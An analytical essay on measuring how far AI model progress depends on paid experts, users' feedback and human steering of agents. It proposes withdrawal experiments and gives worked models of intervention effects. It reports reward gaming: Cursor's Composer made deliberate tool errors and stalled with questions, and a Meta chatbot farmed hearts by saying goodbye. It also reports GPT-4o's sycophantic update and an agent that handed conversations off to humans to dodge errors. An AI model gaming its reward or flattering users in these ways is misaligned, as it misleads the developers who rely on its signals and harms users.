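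An estimate of total spending on human data would have to include Mercor, rivals such as Surge AI and Scale AI, smaller firms, and the graders whom developers hire directly. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI $870 million.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on job advertisements that offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. These are advertised rates, mostly maximums, and the work is often irregular. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train models. Divided among five million people, $410 million is about $80 each for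 half a year, so most of them must have earned little or nothing.

At the low-paid end of the market, the most expensive comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2* cost $0.70, and the slowest took five minutes. If the most expensive comparisons were also the slowest, the rate was $8.40 an hour before any deductions. In 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya who labelled abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

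Demand for general labelling has weakened in places. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 generalist annotators while planning to expand its specialist team tenfold. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work.

Rising spending on human trainers and graders doesn't by itself show that models depend more on people than before. If a developer buys 10,000 hours at $50 one year and 5,000 hours at $200 the next, its spending doubles while the human work halves. Spending also rises when more companies train models, or when developers buy tests that compare finished models but don't improve them. And a developer with a very large computing budget may pay for human data that adds only a little, because even a small lead over a competitor is worth the price. To use spending as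 evidence of dependence, one would need to know the hours, the price per hour, and how much worse the model would be without that work.

The people who comment on this market also have a financial interest in it. Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, but his post also announces $750 million of new investment in Mercor, which sells that knowledge. His claim may be true, but the post includes no experiment in which a model was trained without Mercor's experts.

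Meta came close to testing its dependence on paid trainers and graders by accident when it paused its work with Mercor after a security breach at the company in March 2026. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, and the pause was still in force in late July. It had little visible effect on Mercor's total sales, which had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. No published measurement shows an effect on Meta's models.

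That silence is weak evidence either way, because Meta could buy similar work elsewhere, including from Scale AI, of which it has owned nearly half since 2025. At most, the pause tested how easily Meta could replace Mercor, not whether it could do without experts. Meta could learn more by comparing its next model's progress on the skills Mercor's contractors had been training with its progress on other skills. If those skills fell behind the others, and Meta had not shifted its effort for other reasons, the difference would be an estimate of what the contractors had contributed.

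### Experience or scarcer experts

Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgement will matter much less in training. A model that learns from people's ratings can't discover a better idea than its raters can recognize. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting and observing the results, with rewards from the world, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. People would still choose the goals, and users could say whether they were satisfied.

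Foody and other vendors hold the opposing view, that every skill a model masters moves demand to a rarer one. Once a model writes good summaries, nobody pays for comparisons of summaries, but somebody has to judge its merger contracts. Software can check a proof's validity instantly and without error, but a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for ten years, and even then it is hard to tell whether the drafting was to blame. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) offers some support for the value of experts. It reports substantial gains from modest amounts of training with expert-written rubrics, though one would also expect modest amounts to be enough if experts were needed only briefly.

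Growth in spending doesn't show which view is right, because both predict it for now. Agents need environments to gain experience in, and people have to build many of them. Mercor has prepared for either outcome by buying Deeptune. According to 茄子, it also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and most of the rest to come from AI startups and large companies that want to test and train models for their own work.

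A better test is to repeat the replacement experiment with each new generation of models, in one field where programs can check the results, such as coding, and one where they can't, such as legal advice. If Silver and Sutton are right, developers will be able to replace a growing share of the human labels in both fields before quality falls, and models will keep improving in an environment long after its builders have left. If demand is moving to scarcer experts, replacing all the human labels in legal advice will continue to lower quality, and restoring it will take increasingly qualified people. Recording expert hours per point of improvement would show which is happening, even if hourly pay changes.

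A third possibility is that models overtake the experts who check them. When GPT-6 Astra appeared to fail some of Suvrat Raju's physics problems, several of the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Training the next model on wrong expert labels makes it worse. The test should therefore have a second group of experts, who can see the model's reasoning, review each disagreement between the model and the first group, and should record the share in which they side with the model. If that share keeps rising, the developer is spending more and more on corrections that it should not use.

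## Measuring what models gain from users' corrections

Ordinary users also judge a model's work, without pay and mostly without meaning to train anything. A developer can train on their reactions while the model is in service, so a tester can run a live experiment comparing a copy of the model that keeps learning from users with one that has stopped.

### The signals users leave

Users give explicit signals on purpose, such as ratings and written corrections. The developer infers implicit signals from what people do next.

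| Signal | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-down on a recipe | Few people rate, and they may be rating the tone |
| Written correction | "A cup of flour is about 120 grams" | The user may be wrong |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | A programmer keeps a suggested line of code | People accept code they haven't checked |
| Edit | A lawyer deletes a paragraph from a draft letter | She may have changed her mind about what to say |
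| Repeated request | A student asks the same question in other words | He may just want a second version |
| Abandoned session | A traveller closes the chat after one answer | The answer may have been perfect or useless |

Users rarely rate a chatbot's answers, but they give written feedback much more often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart reaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of messages, repeated the request without feedback in 4.8%, and praised the answer in 1.3%.

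These shares depend on what counts as feedback. Excluding each conversation's opening message raises the 26.5% to 36%. *WildReward* (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages and found negative feedback in only 17%, probably because Jin and colleagues also counted clarifications and refined requests. Some feedback is also unjustified, such as a complaint about a model rightly refusing a request.

### From a keystroke to a changed model

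The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, which its owner renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

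The editor first has to record the programmer's reaction to a suggestion. Cursor's post doesn't give its exact rule for this, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of the system. In that version, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

The developer then turns the reaction into a reward. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

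expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. To maximize its reward, the model should make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Finally, a training program adjusts the weights:

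change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log P(suggestion)

P is the probability the model gave its suggestion, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to raise log P fastest. A positive reward makes similar suggestions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The formula applies only to suggestions from the model being trained. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, although many of them lead to no suggestion.

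### How to run the test

1. Copy the model. Freeze one copy and keep training the other on user signals, with the same instructions and tools for both.
2. Train a third copy on the same conversations with the users' reactions removed. Without it, the tester may credit users with gains that come from extra training.
3. Assign people, rather than single conversations, to the copies at random, and keep them there for several weeks. People adjust to a model, and some faults show only after long use.
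4. Within each group, switch off the product's memory of past conversations for a random half of the users.
5. Compare the copies on acceptance or ratings, and on an outcome that users don't rate, such as whether the code passes hidden tests or whether a customer actually received a refund.

The withdrawal effect of user corrections over that period is the difference between the updated and frozen copies' scores, divided by the updated copy's score. Comparing the updated copy with the third copy shows how much of that difference depends on the reactions themselves.

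*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which studies a conversational assistant, notes that each such live experiment uses up traffic, takes several days and competes for a limited slot. Rare signals require even more traffic. Han and colleagues gave each version of Meta's chatbot at least a million prompts, but at a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts. Their estimate of a 9.7% increase had a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because they treated prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

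### Why ratings are not enough

The same experiment shows what ratings can miss. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction. They measured hearts from live users and used an automated grader, trained on paid annotators' choices, to score helpfulness.

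| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that did best on hearts was the one the company's other grader scored as least helpful.

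OpenAI rolled out a similarly faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

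The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes these and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

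OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a randomized test, but the test relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release check for flattery, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

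Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. The second commitment matters most here because it is the one that could have stopped this release. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

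Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it is still a doubtful second outcome to measure, since people may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them. A better choice is an outcome that can be bad even when the user is happy.

### What Cursor gained

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. On these figures, programmers got about as much useful code as before, with fewer interruptions.

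That is a real improvement, but the post measures it with the same signal the company trained on. It also compares the new model with the previous one rather than with a frozen copy, and doesn't say whether anything else changed between the two.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, updates the weights and tests the result before release. In a live comparison, the new version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

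Whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a useful second outcome than whether someone accepts it, though bad code can also stay in a program for years. The post doesn't say how long an edit had to last, or whether the training reward used the same measure.

Composer learned two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors in tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch with real users, who are trying to get something done, than in a simulation. This is plausible when the user can see the fault. But both tricks exploited how Cursor converted users' reactions into rewards, and the company caught the second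 by monitoring, after the share of edits had begun to fall.

### Learning from conversations

Chatbots rarely get anything as clear as a press of the Tab key. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message instead. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate how probable each word of its original answer would have been:

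signal for a word = log (probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the probability of "water" falls from 60% to 15%, the signal is −1.39 (using natural logarithms), and training makes the word less likely in similar cases without anyone having to label the complaint as negative.

Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The users in these conversations were correcting older OpenAI models, so a model that learns from complaints about its own answers might gain more.

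In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) followed a customer-service agent through five updates between July and October 2026. The Chinese company Meituan used the agent to handle food-delivery complaints in seven regions. An outside AI model inspected the agent's conversations and wrote corrections for its errors, so the agent learned from its failures with real users but not from users' ratings. The last update needed only 280 corrections.

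The error rate in a fixed set of simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4 handled other customers at the same time. User satisfaction with the agent started 4.6 percentage points below satisfaction with GPT-5.4 and ended 1.7 points above it, though the final difference was not statistically significant. But after the first update, the error rate fell by a third while the satisfaction gap widened to 8 points. The comparison with GPT-5.4 helps control for changes in the customers and the software, but measuring how the agent would have scored without the updates would require a frozen copy of the original.

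Jiang and colleagues tried another training method, which lowered the error rate to 1.88%. But the resulting agent handed conversations to a human immediately, which left it few chances to make mistakes, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Measuring the error rate alone would have missed this failure.

### How much comes from memory

A product can also respond to corrections without retraining the model, by storing notes about each user and adding them to later prompts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback this way.

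Jin and colleagues measured both routes. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a control version, the model wrote new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint. They tested each model with and without a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from past conversations. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

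| Model | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Trained without users' corrections | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Trained with users' corrections | 52.0% | 54.9% |

The summary made the untrained model slightly worse, but it added 2.9 points once the model had been trained with corrections. Averaged over both orders (summary first and training first), as in a Shapley value, memory accounts for about 0.9 points of the total gain of 22.4 points, or 4%.

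Most of the rest doesn't depend on the corrections either. Without the summary, training added 19.5 points, of which 13.8 also appeared in the control version. The corrections account for the remaining 5.7 points, or 29% of the gain from training. Both versions still needed the users' requests.

Memory may help more in a commercial product, where it can hold facts such as an allergy or the layout of a company's code, rather than a summary of someone's taste. The gain from corrections was only 2.5 points without a reward model to filter out poor examples. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons made by paid workers, so the value of users' corrections partly depends on that paid work.

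### Who can withhold corrections

Users who want to withhold implicit signals have to change a setting or stop using the product, because even ignoring a suggestion can count as a rejection.

In late 2025, ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans allowed OpenAI to train on conversations unless the user switched this off. In August, Anthropic had begun asking users of Claude's consumer plans to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. Google could also use adults' chats in its Gemini app unless they turned off a setting for saved activity. All three companies excluded business plans from training by default. These policies change often, so a tester should record the settings in force during the experiment. None of the three companies seems to have published opt-out rates.

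Cursor offers some evidence of how many people withhold their data. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a user's prompts, code and editor actions if the user turns Privacy Mode off. With the mode on, it doesn't train on the user's code. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off. In May 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relayed Cursor's statement that 50% of its users had the mode on. That figure may include employees who never chose it themselves, so it isn't the same as an opt-out rate.

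Losing half the reactions at random would increase the sampling error by about 41%, or double the time needed to collect the same number. With 400 million requests a day, Cursor could easily tolerate that, so individual opt-outs probably have little effect unless very many people coordinate them. But the missing half isn't random. If companies withhold more than hobbyists do, the model learns less about the kind of code companies write. Variety among users also matters. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from 10 users.

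A different default can remove far more of the input. Zed, a rival code editor, stores a conversation only if the user rates a response. If its users rated as rarely as Meta's users leave hearts, it would collect feedback on about one response in a thousand.

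## Measuring how much people steer agents at work

An instruction typed halfway through a task can change the result within seconds, while a user's correction may take months to reach a model through training, if it ever does. Steering is also fairly easy to observe, because the software that runs an agent usually records every message and action. But these records only show what people did, so to find out what would have happened without their input, a tester has to prevent some people from steering the agent.

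### Choosing what to count

Suppose a software firm uses an agent to move dental practices' appointment records into a new booking system. Each job takes three hours. The practice's receptionist answers the agent's questions and corrects it, for example when it reads 03/04 as March 4 instead of April 3. The firm does 20 jobs this way, and 20 similar ones in which the agent can't reach anybody. It could then report the receptionists' input in four units:

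| Unit | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 6 of 180, or 3% | Time spent waiting and watching |
| Interventions | 4 per job | Whether each one rescued the job or fixed a typo |
| Decisions | 9 of 60, or 15% | How much each decision mattered |
| Outcomes | 17 of 20 jobs usable with a receptionist, 8 of 20 without | Which of the receptionist's actions made the difference |

The firm can calculate the withdrawal effect only from the outcomes, and it is (17 − 8) / 17, or 53%. With 20 jobs in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 73%, so the firm would need many more jobs for a precise estimate.

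The other units take less work to measure, but each needs a rule. A measure of time has to specify whether it includes waiting. A receptionist may spend only six minutes reading and typing, but if she has to stay at her desk for three hours in case the agent asks something, the practice pays for all 180 minutes. A count of interventions has to specify whether a message with three corrections counts once or three times, and whether the total is per job, per hour or per action. If next year's agent needs the same four interventions for a job twice as long, the number per job stays the same and the number per hour halves. A count of decisions gives "read the dates as day first" the same weight as "delete patients who haven't come for ten years".

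### Keeping a useful log

For each intervention, the log should include:

- the time, and how long the person had been watching;
- whether the agent asked or the person broke in;
- what the person supplied, such as a fact, a password, a preference, a correction or a change of mind;
- what the agent was about to do next;
- a saved copy of the agent's files and messages at that point, so that a tester can restart from there.

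A measure of steering should also cover the instructions people gave beforehand and the work they did on the result afterwards. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that ran unattended for 11 hours to make a large program faster. The two changes that Google kept cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and the loading time by 21%. A log of the run would contain no human input, but the engineers had written the prompts and rule files that guided the agent, and in review they rejected four of its other changes.

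The reasons people intervene matter as much as the number of interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the model behind the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to sort a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
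|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
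| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction. When someone interrupted to take the next step themselves, the agent may have been doing fine, so a raw count of interruptions overstates how often the agent needed help. A company could also prevent some of the agent's own stops without improving the model, for example by giving the agent the right passwords in advance.

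Turn lengths are just as easy to misread. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. One could use the same data to argue that agents work alone for three quarters of an hour or that they stop within a minute. A faster model also finishes sooner, so a shorter turn doesn't necessarily mean more human input.

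### What a log leaves open

Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a fall of 39%. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, but staff may also have written better instructions, chosen different tasks or watched less closely. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the work had become less dependent on them. Over the same period the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which makes inattention a less likely explanation but doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

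Comparing sessions with and without interventions doesn't solve the problem, because people intervene more often when a task is hard. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. People intervene in 100 of the easy tasks, raising the success rate for those 100 from 95% to 98%, and in 600 of the hard tasks, raising the rate for those 600 from 40% to 70%. Tasks with an intervention then succeed 74% of the time, and tasks without one succeed 78% of the time. The interventions look harmful in the log, even though they helped with both kinds of task. Preventing all interventions would lower overall success from 77% to 67.5%, a withdrawal effect of 12%.

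A log can still provide an upper limit on the withdrawal effect. A task that succeeded without an intervention would presumably have succeeded with the person locked out too, so the effect can't exceed the share of successful tasks in which someone intervened. In this example the limit is 34%, almost three times the true figure, because many of the hard tasks would have succeeded anyway.

The limit holds only if the agent works the same way whether or not anyone is there. It also covers only interventions during the task, not the opening instructions that the task depends on.

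### Locking the person out

1. Choose real tasks from the log at random, without looking at whether anyone intervened, and restore the files to their original state. Use copies of the company's systems so that an unsupervised agent can't email real patients.
2. Assign each task at random to one of three conditions. In the first, a person steers as usual. In the second, the person answers the agent's questions but can't interrupt. In the third, nobody is available, and the agent is told so.
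3. Keep the opening instructions the same. In an extra series, let people rewrite them knowing that they will be locked out, which shows how much of the steering could happen in advance.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the condition judge the results, and add an objective check where possible, such as whether every appointment appears in the new system.
5. Run each task several times and report the results by task length.

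The second condition separates answering the agent's questions from watching its work, which logs tend to combine. If the agent does as well when people only answer its questions, the company can stop paying them to watch. If it does much worse, the people watching were catching errors that the agent doesn't recognize.

A version that takes fewer resources is to restart the agent from the copy saved just before an intervention and let it continue alone. This shows how much difference that intervention made. As with other withdrawal effects, the results for several interventions in one task can't be added together to get their combined effect.

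### Who decides in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses decisions as its unit of measurement. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed every meaningful decision in each session. It classed a decision as planning if it concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counted as finished, and as execution if it concerned, for example, which files to change or what code to write. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

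On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around 10 actions per prompt. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, the agent took about eight actions per turn. When the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

People's overall share of decisions depends on the mix of planning and execution decisions, so it is better to report the two percentages separately. In a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, people would make 7.5 of the 25, or 30%. If the project grew to 80 execution decisions with the same plan, their share would drop to 23%, even though they still made the same percentage of each kind.

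The study also compared users by their expertise at the task. The model rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they usually corrected Claude or Claude usually corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Claude took about 12 actions and produced 3,200 words of output per prompt from experts, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

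| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble that users abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and found at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, finished work saved to the project, or the user's explicit confirmation. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence. Most of the gain from knowing the subject came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge helped nearly as much as mastery. Having a software job mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%.

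These comparisons control for the kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. But experts may still choose tasks that suit the agent better in ways these categories miss. A more serious problem is that the expertise rating comes from the same transcript as the success rating. If a session goes badly because the agent misunderstands something, the user may look confused, and the model may rate her as less expert. The study also excludes sessions in which nobody was interacting with the agent, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. It can't show whether anyone later used the code.

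The result also doesn't measure the effect of withdrawing human input, since novices steer too. If the whole difference were due to expertise, replacing a more experienced user with a novice would cut verified success by roughly half. Removing the user altogether could reduce it more, or less if a novice's instructions sometimes do harm.

### AI research as a test case

AI companies can observe steering unusually well, because they build the agents and employ many of the heaviest users. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of staff sessions with Claude Code succeeded, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections.

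The company also had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers kept normal hours, the agents worked about ten times as long. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

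A third test compared models' and researchers' choices of what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. It preferred an earlier model's suggestion 51% of the time.

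The company deliberately picked moments when the researchers' choice was weak, so this result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the model would come out ahead overall only if more than two thirds of all research decisions were weak. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions to see where they led, either.

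OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures time and interventions instead. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so people accounted for about 24% of working time. But in the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By the reasoning above, locking people out of such tasks could have turned more than half of the successes into failures, or far fewer. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

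Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but people remain involved. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents worked without human input. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These early results cover only one technique. They also compare the agents with a finished human result, so they don't show how well the same agents would have done with a researcher's guidance.

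### Why these results fit together

AI could write over 80% of a company's code while 88% of its code changes need people. The first figure is a share of code and the second is a share of code changes, so a company reporting the first doesn't necessarily depend on people less than one reporting the second.

| Result | What it counts | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% written by Claude | Lines of code | Chose the work, directed and reviewed it |
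| 76% success | Open-ended sessions | Set the task |
| 97% of the gap, against 23% | Progress on one research problem | Chose the problem and the scoring |
| 64% better than the researcher | Next steps where the researcher's was weak | Did the work up to that point |
| Over half with an intervention | Successful tasks of 4–8 hours | Stepped in at least once |
| About 88% with a person | Code changes | Steered or contributed |
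| At most 15% of the improvement | One new training technique | Set the goal |

A code change counts towards Google's 88% even if the person contributed very little. Suppose each change involves ten execution decisions and people make 20% of them, as in the Claude Code study. If the decisions were independent, the chance that the agent made all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so a person would have made at least one decision in 89% of changes. Real decisions aren't independent, and the result is close to Google's figure only by coincidence. But the calculation shows that people can make a small share of the decisions and still contribute to nearly every piece of work.

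The results also depend on how much of the problem people had already settled. The agents did extremely well when they had a fixed goal and a score they could check at any time, but poorly when they had to invent a new technique. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks for AI research are limited to narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. A person who chooses the right problem and score may contribute a great deal without interrupting the agent.

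Automating most of the work may not speed up the whole project much. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time, and choosing experiments, waiting for results and reviewing code take the rest. If agents make the programming ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. This is one way AI could write most of Google's code while the company reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research.

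Other evidence suggests a larger effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The two companies may also differ. A faster pace doesn't show that people matter less, since each researcher may now be steering more work.

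### Why longer tasks can restore dependence

A simple model shows how steering can remain important while agents improve. Suppose a task has k steps. At each step, the agent makes a serious error with probability p, and the person catches and fixes it with probability c. An error gets through only if the agent makes it and the person misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − c). The task succeeds if no error gets through at any step:

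success = (1 − p(1 − c))ᵏ

If the person is locked out, c is zero, which leaves (1 − p)ᵏ. The table assumes that a person who is present catches 80% of errors.

| Steps | Error rate per step | Success with the person | Success without | Withdrawal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 82% | 36% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 82% | 37% | 55% |

Making the agent ten times more reliable nearly eliminates the dependence on the person. But if the company then gives it tasks ten times as long, the dependence returns to almost its original level. The withdrawal effect depends on the average number of errors the person catches per task, k × p × c, and is approximately 1 − e^(−kpc), where e is about 2.718. That average is 0.8 in the first and last rows and 0.08 in the middle row.

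A manager who tracks interventions per step would miss this, because that rate falls from 4% in the first row to 0.4% in the last, while the loss from removing the person stays almost the same.

How the withdrawal effect changes as models improve depends on which tasks people give them. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing alone. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months. If people always gave agents tasks of that length, agents would succeed 50% of the time alone and about 87% of the time with a person who catches 80% of errors. The withdrawal effect would then stay at 43% however good the models became. If people mostly kept giving agents the same tasks, the effect would soon approach zero. Most real work probably falls between these two cases, and the median Claude Code turn of 45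 seconds suggests many users give agents tasks far shorter than the models can handle.

The catch rate can change too, because checking 200 steps is harder than checking 20 and rare errors are easier to miss. If c falls from 80% to 40% in the last row, success with the person drops from 82% to 55% and the withdrawal effect drops from 55% to 33%. A tester who looked only at the withdrawal effect might conclude that the agent had become more independent, when the person had become worse at catching its errors. This is another reason to publish both success rates.

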